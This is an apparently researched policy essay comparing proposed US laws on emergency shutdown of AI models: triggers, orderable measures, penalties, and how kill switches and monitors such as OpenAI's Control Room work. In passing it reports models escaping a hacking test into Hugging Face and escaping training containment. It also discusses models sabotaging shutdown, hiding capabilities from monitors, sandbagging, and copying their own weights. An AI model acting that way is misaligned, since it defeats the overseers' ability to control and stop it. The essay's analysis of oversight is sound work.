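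The AI Kill Switch Act's conditions for being a covered entity all refer to the same "technology". If that means a particular model, an unreleased one fails two of them, since no third party can use it and it has produced no revenue. Even a released model would not meet the conditions at first. If a company launched one in February 2027 and sold $2 billion of access by December, the model still wouldn't make the company a covered entity until January 2028, because it had no revenue in 2026.

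The bill could also be read more broadly, because its shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity". This suggests that a company covered because of an older product must also be able to stop its other large models. OpenAI's income from ChatGPT might then bring the prototype that broke into Hugging Face under the bill, leaving aside whether the incident would meet the trigger. On either reading, the bill does not cover a laboratory that has trained a powerful model but sells nothing.

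The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights for anyone to download. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a covered company to stop running the model on its own servers, but most people with copies would have too little revenue to be covered. A FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It doesn't bind someone who downloaded the weights earlier and runs them independently. The bill extends orders to modified versions of a model, but that doesn't by itself bind an unconnected person who makes one. RAAIA reaches further because it requires a permit to possess the weights of a high-concern system. Its drafters acknowledged that an open-source system might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market".

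Both House bills cover foreign developers that do enough business with Americans. The FRONTIER Act covers entities operating in "foreign commerce", which would include a foreign company that sells access to American customers but probably not one with no American business. The AI Kill Switch Act has no nationality test and allows investigations abroad "consistent with applicable law". However, American courts generally presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and a company without American staff or assets could ignore an order anyway. An order would be easier to enforce against an American company that hosts the foreign model. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a host that meets its revenue test, but the FRONTIER Act would cover one only if it were working with the developer or had trained a frontier model itself.

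The largest gap concerns stolen models. A thief who runs a stolen model privately is not a covered entity under the AI Kill Switch Act, and is not a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act unless they train the model further. Prosecutors could still charge the thief under ordinary criminal law, and under RAAIA the thief would also be holding the weights without a permit. The FRONTIER Act also does little to prevent theft. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "storage" of a model, but its emergency section covers only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could make continued use conditional on better security, but would have no clear power over weights that a developer had only stored on a poorly protected disk.

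The same gap appears if a model copies itself onto someone else's computers. The AI Kill Switch Act counts a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, but the order would go to the company that operates the model, not the owner of the machines running the copy.

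## What must happen before an order can be given

The AI Kill Switch Act allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred, while the FRONTIER Act requires a finding of risk. RAAIA requires a presidential declaration for its strongest measures.

### The covered incident

The Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order under the AI Kill Switch Act after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds of covered incident, all of which must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

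- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the clause on deaths and damage requires actual harm. The others describe warning signs, so the Secretary could act before a disaster as long as the system had already shown one of those signs. The incident doesn't have to be ongoing, because one that the company ended last month still "has occurred", but the action ordered must be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy".

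The shutdown clause doesn't specify who or what must be interfering with a shutdown instruction. A press account on Lieu's website, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, describes an AI trying to "evade shutdown orders", but the clause would also cover an employee who blocked an instruction or a hacker who intercepted it. The first instruction would normally come from the company, because the Secretary can't order a shutdown until an incident has occurred.

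The harm clause counts deaths but not injuries, and the bill doesn't define economic damages, so they might include sales lost during an outage. The harm doesn't have to come from one event. If a medical chatbot's errors killed one patient a month, the Secretary could argue after ten months that the clause applied. It is less clear whether the clause would apply if a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen. The developer didn't intend that use, but it could argue that the terrorist's conduct, rather than the model's, caused the deaths.

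The bill sets no minimum level of seriousness for concealment. A coding assistant that deletes a log entry to hide a failed command has concealed an action from a monitor. Companies that run models for hundreds of millions of people probably see small episodes like this all the time, so on a literal reading the Secretary would nearly always have grounds for some order against them. The proportionality requirement would then be the main limit on such orders. The bill excuses minor violations of the law that companies correct within 30 days, but it makes no similar allowance for minor incidents.

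A loss-of-control scenario is one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, again outside testing. The bill gives four examples:

- the system disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context";
- it changes operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation;
- it subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

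The words "including with respect to" leave the legal status of the examples that follow unclear. If each example is enough alone, a model that switches off a safety filter to finish its assigned task is out of control. If the examples only illustrate unintended goals, the Secretary would also have to show that the model was pursuing a goal other than finishing the task. AI agents often break rules while pursuing a goal that someone gave them, and many of these cases may count as out of control only under the first reading.

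The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's determination and requires no written explanation before the order, though the Secretary must describe the determination to Congress afterwards. A lower threshold appears elsewhere in the bill, where the Secretary must consider requiring companies to have graduated technical controls for use on "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". The subsection on emergency orders doesn't include that threshold.

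### The testing exclusion

Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to find it before the public does. If every successful provocation counted as a covered incident, companies would have a reason to test less. The bill therefore excludes testing from its definitions of both a covered incident and a loss-of-control scenario.

The exclusion causes problems when a test goes wrong, as in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the new power. On that reading, the break-in was still part of the test because the models were looking for its answers.

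The other reading relies on the AI Kill Switch Act's definition of red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment". OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once the models had reached the internet, and Hugging Face had never agreed to be part of a test. This reading fits the sponsors' purpose better, because they cited the incident as a reason for the bill. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. A company could argue that this testing doesn't require a controlled environment, since that is one of the features that distinguish red-teaming from structured testing in general. It could then use the failure of its own test as a defence. Congress could resolve this by limiting the exclusion to effects inside the test environment.

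Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the Secretary would have to fit the incident into one of the four categories. Nobody is known to have died, so loss of control would be the obvious choice. But the models were apparently pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, which was to solve the test, so the Secretary would probably need the broader reading of the examples, under which getting around a safety restriction is enough.

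### Imminent catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must find that a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activity will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

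- provides help, not publicly available, with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or a user.

The bill excludes the risk from information that people could find in much the same form outside a foundation model, its term for a general-purpose AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so deaths from a lawful military use of a model wouldn't count, however many there were. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software is excluded if the model didn't materially contribute to it. The value of shares doesn't count as property, so a stock-market panic is excluded unless it leads to some other loss.

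These thresholds look much higher than the AI Kill Switch Act's 10 deaths and $100 million, but they apply to harm that might happen, so a model that has never hurt anyone could meet the FRONTIER Act's trigger. If a system killed 20 people through a fault its developer has since fixed, the remaining risk may be too small to meet it.

"Imminent" also sets a lower bar than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which doesn't require the harm itself to be close. A model that might help a terrorist in the next five years arguably presents a risk today. American environmental law supports that reading. The Clean Air Act's emergency clause, *42 USC 7603*, lets the government act on evidence that a source of pollution "is presenting an imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court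 interpreted similar words in a hazardous-waste law and explained that the threat must exist now, although people may not feel its effects until later.

A developer would reply that Congress does not create emergency procedures for distant dangers. It could also contest the word "material", since the bill sets no minimum probability. One official might consider a 1 percent chance of catastrophe material, while another might require 20 percent.

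### The written finding and the 72-hour referral

The Secretary of Commerce must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons for it. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic gave no reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must apply them to the case in a technical assessment before the Secretary makes the finding. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, though, and if there are none, the assessment isn't required.

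A provisional order, which must come first, requires less than this. The Secretary only has to make a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists, and can do so without a technical assessment. The bill sets no standard of evidence for that determination. The order must state its preliminary basis and describe "with reasonable particularity" what gives rise to the danger. The company must also get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary determines in writing that there isn't time. Only a final order requires the full finding, and the Secretary can issue one only while a provisional order is in force.

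Some of the evidence would come from developers, who must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, unauthorised modification or theft of them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model. It also covers deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

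Under the FRONTIER Act, a critical safety incident doesn't by itself permit an order, so a company that admits to one can still argue that no catastrophic risk remains. A company that reports a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security grounds to act against it. Its lawyers would therefore have a strong reason to interpret the definition of a covered incident narrowly.

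The other source is the independent verification organizations, which must refer dangers within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes one condition for a referral, that the assessor determines a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill also requires that the model fail to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could therefore decide that a very useful model posed an imminent risk and still have no duty to refer it. The Secretary could issue an order against the same model, because the Secretary's finding doesn't require weighing benefits.

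Assessors have reasons both to understate and to overstate a model's risks. The developer chooses its assessor, which might discourage the assessor from reporting problems. But Commerce must revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The 72 hours start when the assessor makes its determination, not at the first sign of danger, and a cautious assessor could take weeks to reach that point.

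Only "very large" developers would have to hire assessors. These are companies that, over the previous three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They would have up to a year to hire an assessor after Commerce licenses the first one with capacity, so the Secretary might have to issue early emergency orders without any referrals.

### RAAIA's presidential declaration

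Section 16 of RAAIA lets the president declare an emergency because of a national security risk related to AI, according to Mowshowitz. The imminence requirement applies to the administrator's catch-all power, which covers unlisted measures "to protect against an imminent major security risk".

The model law uses the phrase "major security risks" throughout, including in its tiers for AI systems. Its definition of a medium-concern system lists "bioweapons, cyberattacks, and fully autonomous artificial agents" as example threats. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) describes the emergency powers in similarly general terms, as a way to address "imminent AI threats".

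A trigger this broad would cover almost any serious danger, including one nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law. It would also give a court few criteria for judging the president's decision. A president might see a national security risk in a foreign rival's lead, or in a domestic company's refusal to work with the military, though neither much resembles an escaped model.

### Events, predictions and mistakes

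Drafters have to choose whether an order should wait for harm, and whether it should depend on an observable event or an official's judgement. An order that depends on an observable event can still come before any harm. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares AI shutdown with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions. A plant can stop at a set pressure, before anything explodes, because engineers know roughly what pressure the vessel can bear. AI developers have no comparable measure of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's provision on published methods is meant to supply one, but it will work only if the Secretary has sound methods to publish.

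Predictions produce false alarms, especially when real dangers are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 models are truly dangerous, and that a test detects nine of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990. Officials would see about 59 alarms, about 50 of them false. If they waited for an incident instead, they would avoid most of the false alarms, but all 10 dangerous models would keep running until something went wrong.

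The better choice depends on how much the orders cost and how much damage they prevent. If each order cost the economy $1 billion, acting on all the alarms would cost $59 billion. If every dangerous model would otherwise cause $100 billion in damage, the orders would prevent $900 billion in total. But if only one dangerous model in 20 would have caused such damage, the orders would prevent an average of $45 billion, less than they cost. Nobody knows the real figures, and both House bills leave officials to guess at them.

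The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have happened, which seems to reduce guesswork much more for deaths than for concealment. Nobody can observe a model's "intention" directly, so investigators would have to infer it from the model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity. If a model hides something successfully, its monitors won't know there is anything to report.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, Lawfare, 2026) objects that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" when a shutdown is justified, who would order it, and what it would turn off. The criticism about justification applies best to RAAIA and to words such as "material" and "high-stakes". It is less fair to the numerical thresholds, although a threshold of 10 deaths is clear only because the Secretary has to wait for the deaths to happen. More precise wording would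 help with the testing exclusion, but officials would still have to judge how likely a new model is to help someone make a weapon.

### Five hard cases

The table applies each trigger to five situations, leaving aside whether the company is one the law covers.

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | RAAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | No, if the break-in was part of the test. Possibly, if the test ended when the models escaped | Possibly, while the models were loose | Yes, if the president saw a national security risk |
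| A person steals a model's weights | Not until the model's conduct causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Doubtful, though the developer must report the theft | Yes, on the same condition |
| A model hides its abilities but harms no one | Yes in ordinary use, no in a test | Only if the hidden abilities create a catastrophic risk | Possibly, but the permit rules might apply first |
| A pre-release test gives an alarming result | No | Yes, if release or internal use would be dangerous enough | Possibly, but the agency could refuse a permit |
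| A developer releases dangerous open weights | Not until an incident follows | Yes before release, with little use afterwards | Yes, but recall may be impossible |

The Hugging Face break-in fits two of the routes to catastrophe listed in the FRONTIER Act, since the models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. There is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion, so to issue an order, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to predict something worse, such as a similar attack on a hospital network. That fear was reasonable while the models were active on the internet. Once OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, the company was no longer using it in any way that an order could suspend.

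Each trigger depends on who acts, as the theft of model weights shows. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a model obtaining its own weights without permission counts as a loss of control, but a spy stealing them does not. The FRONTIER Act classes the spy's theft as a critical safety incident, but allows an order only if the developer's own activity presents the risk. The Secretary could argue that running the model on a compromised network invites another theft, but an order on that basis would not affect the copy already taken.

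A model that hides its abilities will often do so by deliberately performing badly in an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes sandbagging because it happens in structured testing, even though developers are most likely to look for dangerous abilities during tests. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident has a narrower exclusion, for evaluations "designed to elicit such behavior". A model that deceived its developer during an ordinary test of its biology knowledge could still trigger a report if the deception subverted the developer's monitoring and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

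The case for a predictive trigger is strongest before release. If a test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act on the result, while the AI Kill Switch Act leaves the decision to the company. The Secretary would have to consider the model as the company planned to deploy it. Developers often test a model without its usual safeguards, so an alarming result doesn't prove that the finished product would be dangerous. A power to act on test results might also encourage some developers to test less. An outside assessor examining their records would make that difficult for very large developers, but smaller ones would have no assessor.

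For a model with open weights, the Secretary of Commerce would have to act before publication, when the planned release could count as an impending risk. The developer might argue that other models already give the same help. The FRONTIER Act treats this argument inconsistently. Its exclusion for public information does not apply to information available only from another foundation model, which favours the Secretary. But its clause on weapons covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", and makes no exception for assistance that is public because another company's model provides it. The first developer to publish a model that could help make a weapon might therefore weaken the legal case for stopping the next developer.

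## What can be ordered, from throttling to seizing weights

Once the trigger is met, an official must choose a measure. The mildest would slow a model down or cut off a few accounts, and the harshest would take the model away from its developer or stop work across the industry. The AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers models that are already running, while the FRONTIER Act also covers models in development. RAAIA, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model law, goes much further. The table's entries for RAAIA rely on Mowshowitz's section-by-section account.

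| Measure | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | RAAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow inference | Probably | Yes | Yes, as a safety precaution |
| Disable a capability | Probably | Yes | Yes, as a safety precaution |
| Suspend particular users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop inference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shut the system down | Yes | Yes, by suspending deployment and internal use | Yes |
| Halt training | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
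| Bar internal use | Yes, if the law covers the model | Yes | Yes |
| Take the weights | No clear power | No | Yes |
| Limit hardware | Only computing used for the system | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Impose a general moratorium | No | No | Yes |

### Measures against a running model

Throttling means limiting how fast a model answers or how many chips it can use. It would slow an attack on computer networks by thousands of automated agents and give defenders time, but it would do little about a model that explains how to make a pathogen, because one slow answer may be enough. An official would want to disable a capability in that case, for example by blocking questions about laboratory biology while still letting the model write software.

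The AI Kill Switch Act lists both measures in a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which is outside its emergency subsection. The Secretary of Homeland Security must consider this framework when writing the rule on shutdown capability. The framework also includes moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

The emergency subsection lets the Secretary order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The action "may include" stopping inference, ending user access, suspending particular access and shutting the system down. Throttling is milder than any of these, so a court would probably accept it as proportionate. But a company might be unable to comply quickly if the Secretary's rule hadn't required it to build the means to throttle.

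A suspension can apply to an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky. A use pattern might be any session in which the model scans networks for weaknesses, so suspending it would stop both criminals and security researchers. The risk can be a covered incident or a possible breach of the company's terms of service, which the company writes itself. The proportionality requirement should prevent the Secretary from using an order to enforce the terms against people who had nothing to do with the incident.

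The bill lists stopping inference and shutting down as separate actions but doesn't define either. The difference may matter for AI agents, which work through other software. After the model stops producing outputs, a program it wrote earlier could still be running. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software, hardware and tools that operate autonomously by using AI, so a shutdown order could arguably cover some programs written by agents.

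Users get less protection than the word "proportionate" suggests. The Secretary must make the order proportionate to the incident, but need not weigh the harm it might do to a hospital or power company that relies on the model. The bill tells the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure only when writing the rule on technical capability. A company that receives an order must notify operators and users "to the extent practicable", but only after the order arrives, so the model may already be off by the time they are notified.

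### Whether the Kill Switch Act could stop a training run

The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention halting training. The argument that it allows this anyway depends on the open-ended words "may include". If a model has sabotaged a shutdown instruction and its developer is using the same method to train a larger one, pausing the larger run would look like a proportionate response.

But courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific examples beside it. All four examples concern a model in operation, and the section's title refers to "deployment-corrections". The larger model also might not count as covered technology yet, because a training run in its first weeks may not have used $100 million of computing. That isn't decisive, since the order is addressed to the company, which the earlier model has already brought under the law. Still, a developer would have the stronger case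 in arguing that Congress would have mentioned training if it had meant to include it.

An order to stop inference would also stop reinforcement learning, because that kind of training depends on the model producing answers to be graded. The developer could probably still train a new model from scratch.

This gap may not matter in some emergencies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that if dangerous systems already exist, governments need to focus on inference, and measures aimed at training become less relevant. The AI Kill Switch Act's trigger fits that situation, because the model has already done something wrong. The gap would matter most if investigators traced the problem to a training method that the developer was still using.

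### The reach of a FRONTIER Act order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict "the whole or any part" of a model's development, deployment or internal use, but the Act doesn't list technical measures. An order can apply to particular people, purposes or channels of access, and can depend on whether the developer has put specified safeguards in place. For example, the Secretary could prohibit a model's use for hacking, allow only approved laboratories to use it, or suspend public access until the developer adds a filter.

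Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic shows why this flexibility is useful. He restricted foreigners because he was relying on export law, although the reported problem was a jailbreak anyone could use. Under section 8, if he had found an imminent catastrophic risk, he could have addressed the jailbreak directly. He could also have imposed the same restriction as in June, because "categories of persons" is broad enough to include foreign nationals. The bill doesn't require him to choose the narrowest effective order, but he would have to rescind any part no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk.

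Each order must name the developer and the models, describe the restrictions, and set a timetable for compliance. It must also state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the risk. The Secretary can issue an order even if no corrective action is available. An order takes effect when the developer receives it.

A poorly drafted order could block work to fix the model. The bill doesn't define "development", so an order restricting it could cover the fine-tuning needed to remove a dangerous ability. A ban on internal use could prevent the developer's own staff from testing whether the repair had worked. An order that suspended only deployment would be less likely to block outside testers, because the definition of "deploy" excludes giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The Secretary could exempt repair and testing, since orders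 can distinguish between purposes, but the bill doesn't require this.

#### Modified and derived models

A developer could try to avoid an order by changing the model slightly and giving it a new name. The FRONTIER Act therefore extends an order to any version produced by modifying the weights, unless the order provides otherwise. Its examples of modification are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantization (storing each weight less precisely to save memory), pruning (removing weights that contribute little) and merging with another model.

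The order also covers "derived" models, which the developer creates after receiving the order and trains "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without this clause, a developer could use distillation to reproduce many of the restricted model's abilities in a model that shared none of its weights.

The clause could also affect ordinary work, because developers often use one model to write or grade training material for the next. An order against a released model might automatically stop its successor, even if the successor hadn't inherited the fault. The bill doesn't make clear how much training material amounts to a "substantial part", or whether "developed after service" covers a model that was still being trained when the order arrived. The Secretary could settle both questions in the order, or name the successor separately.

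#### Affiliates and people acting in concert

An order binds the developer, its affiliates, and the successors and assigns of both, so a company couldn't avoid the order by selling the model to a sister company. It also binds anyone who knows about the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the restricted activity. This wording closely follows the federal court rule on whom an injunction binds. A cloud provider that kept hosting a suspended model for the developer would probably be covered, as would a contractor that kept training it, but only if they knew about the order.

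The FRONTIER Act's definition of "affiliate" seems to contain a drafting mistake. It requires one company to control another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, covers a company's grandparent but not its direct parent. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the more usual definition, which covers control of any kind. Congress could easily correct the mistake. Even without a correction, a direct parent that knew about a FRONTIER Act order and helped its subsidiary evade it would be acting in concert.

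### RAAIA's wider list

According to Mowshowitz, section 16 of RAAIA would let the president, in a declared emergency, halt frontier AI activities, up to a general moratorium, and suspend the permits for them. The president could also impose safety precautions, restrict access to hardware and take possession of model weights. A final clause allows "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the administrator considers necessary against an imminent major security risk.

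Suspending a permit may be the most precise of these powers. RAAIA requires separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment, each tied to a particular system. Officials could suspend a model's deployment permit and still let its developer study it. Suspending the permit for the weights would be much harsher, since the developer could no longer lawfully keep them.

Limits on hardware would help when officials knew where a dangerous model was running but not who controlled it. Such limits could also stop a model that had copied itself onto someone else's machines. But data centers serve many customers, so cutting power to one building might stop a bank's records system along with the model. Neither House bill gives officials a general power over chips.

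A moratorium suits cases where many companies' models share a flaw. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to make a separate finding against each developer, even if the evidence was nearly identical. Under RAAIA, the president could stop all of them at once, but would also stop companies whose models didn't have the flaw.

Chilson called RAAIA's emergency powers "dictatorial". He quoted provisions for "taking full possession and control of specified locations or equipment" and for guards to remove unauthorised people. He also wrote that the administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software during a presidential emergency, and direct federal law enforcement officers. In his reply, Green-Lowe disputed how long the powers would last without the president's approval, but not the description of seizures.

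The physical powers are easier to defend than the final clause. If a company refused to turn off a dangerous model, officials would need some way to enter the building, and the drafters were right to plan for this. The final clause lets officials deal with dangers that nobody foresaw, but it makes the list much less of a limit, because an official denied a power elsewhere in the section could try to claim it under this clause.

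The Center for AI Policy's 2025 version, RAIA, kept the emergency powers. In its announcement, the Center promised "specific procedures for government intervention" and provisions for compensating innocent parties, which might include the bank whose records system went down with the data center. RAIA's $1 billion training threshold would also exempt smaller companies. These changes answer some of the complaints about collateral damage, though compensation would do little for someone who needed the bank's systems during the outage.

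### What it means to seize weights

Seizing weights is more complicated than seizing a car because weights are a file. Officials could copy the file, leaving the developer with the original, remove it from the developer's control, or delete it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Copying the weights would give investigators something to test but leave the developer able to run the model. Removal would require officials to find every copy, including those in backups and on the machines that serve customers. They would also need the checkpoints, or versions saved during training, because a developer could use a late one to rebuild something close to the finished model at a fraction of the original cost. Deletion would require the same search, and officials would then have trouble proving that no copy had survived.

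If a government agency kept the weights, it would become a target for the same spies who might have attacked the developer, and intelligence services might want to use a model that was good at hacking. Leaving the file with the developer would avoid these problems, but officials would have to trust the company they had just acted against. As a compromise, the developer could keep the encrypted file while an agency held the only key, so neither could run the model alone. OpenAI encrypted its prototype after the Hugging Face break-in, apparently on its own initiative.

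The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company that receives an order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of how the system has been operating. An order to delete the weights would contradict this duty. The bill doesn't expressly let officials take a copy of the weights, although the Secretary can subpoena "documents" and could argue that a data file is one.

Investigators can use the weights to try to reproduce the behaviour and check whether other models share the fault. The company may need the same evidence to show that the order was a mistake, and it can use the weights to restore service if it wins. Deletion would prevent all of these uses and destroy a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

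Deletion makes more sense when the main danger is that the weights will leak. Suppose destroying a model would cost $1 billion in lost value and evidence, and its theft would cause $100 billion in damage. Destruction would be worthwhile if the chance of theft was above 1 percent. The chance might be below that for an encrypted copy on a disconnected machine, but above it for a copy on the developer's ordinary network. The AI Kill Switch Act requires preservation in both cases and sets no minimum security standard or end date.

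The duty to preserve evidence also starts only when an order arrives. A company has 15 days to report an incident and may spend that time retraining the model to remove the fault. Unless the company saved the original weights, investigators would then be studying a different model from the one that caused the incident. Starting the duty when the company learns of an incident would close this gap.

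Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary forbid a developer to use a model, but it contains no power to seize or delete the weights and no duty to preserve them. A developer could respond to an order by deleting the model, as a precaution or to hide what had gone wrong. Federal obstruction law already makes it a crime to destroy records to impede an investigation, but proving the motive could be difficult.

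### Penalties for disobedience

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that violates the emergency subsection faces a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations carry up to $2 million a day. The higher limit also applies to the duties that come with an order, so a company that shuts down its model promptly could still be fined up to $20 million a day for failing to preserve the weights. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary must give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider its culpability, past violations and efforts to comply.

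An exception could weaken these penalties considerably. A violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a company's shutdown mechanism failed when the order arrived, the model could run for weeks without a fine. Congress may have meant to excuse small errors in paperwork and equipment, but the exception doesn't exclude emergency orders.

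The FRONTIER Act sets a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. A company that ignored an order for 30 days could owe up to $300 million, compared with $600 million under the other bill. The penalty applies to everyone the order binds, including a cloud provider acting in concert with the developer.

Fines this large would ruin some companies but not the biggest. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for coverage under the AI Kill Switch Act, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine would be about 15 percent of daily revenue. If the order affected the larger company's main product, paying the fine might cost less than obeying.

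Personal liability is harder to treat as a business expense. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation, faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. An executive could therefore go to prison for telling engineers to keep a suspended model running. The AI Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty, but it lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to sue, and anyone who disobeyed a resulting court order could be held in contempt.

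Both bills therefore let the Attorney General seek a court order while fines are still accumulating. The FRONTIER Act makes that order easier to get. Once the government shows that someone has violated an emergency order or is about to, the court must order compliance, and the government doesn't have to give the usual proof that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

RAAIA has the longest prison terms. Mowshowitz reports a felony sentence of 10 to 25 years for people who ignore an emergency order and fail to take steps within their power to comply. The limit to steps within their power should protect an engineer who tries to stop a model and can't. Mowshowitz wondered whether the penalties needed to be so severe but guessed they were acceptable because prosecutors would have to prove knowing or open defiance.

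He was more critical of how RAAIA grades its other offences. Training a model after the agency has refused a permit is a felony, but using or improving a frontier model without ever applying is a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in prison. A developer that expected a refusal would therefore have a reason not to apply, and the agency might know nothing about the model until an emergency began.

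## Whether a shutdown order can be carried out

Fines and prison terms give a company a reason to obey an emergency order, but they don't ensure that its shutdown equipment works. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. A monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to stop the run, but a federal order would have required several more steps.

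### From the signature to the machines

The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't say how the Secretary of Homeland Security must deliver a shutdown order, and it doesn't require companies to keep anyone on duty to receive one. An order sent on a Friday evening, as Lutnick's June letter was, could sit unread in a general inbox all weekend. The company would also lose time to contest it, because the 48 hours it has to ask for reconsideration start when the order is issued, not when the company receives it.

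The recipient then has to check that the order is genuine, since a convincing forgery could lead a company to switch off its own product. With a digital signature and an agreed phone number, the recipient could verify the order in minutes, but only if both sides had arranged them beforehand.

Next, somebody with enough authority has to act. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes OpenAI's August procedures, which allow up to 30 minutes for an alert to reach staff after the monitors detect concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the run. An official order would spare them that judgement, but the company's lawyers might want to debate what it covered. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the company to preserve the weights, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". It sets no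 deadline for the shutdown itself, so the Secretary would have to write one into the order.

Engineers also have to find everything the order covers. A large developer may be running the same model for customers, for its own staff and in dozens of experiments, and any job the engineers miss will keep running. OpenAI built a central system called Control Room to track and stop its research jobs. The company described its wider safeguards on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to that statement, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, Control Room takes at most 35 seconds to stop a research model's output after an instruction to halt the job.

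A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. The stop is delayed because permissions are held in a cache, a temporary store that takes a little while to update. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

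The 35-second delay is short, but it covers only the last step, because OpenAI's *Control Room* counts it from "a decision to intervene". If staff used the full hour that the August procedures allow, the technical delay would add about 1 percent to that hour. The system works by refusing inference, so pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of text, would probably need a different control. The 35-second figure also doesn't apply to customer services, which have their own takedown system.

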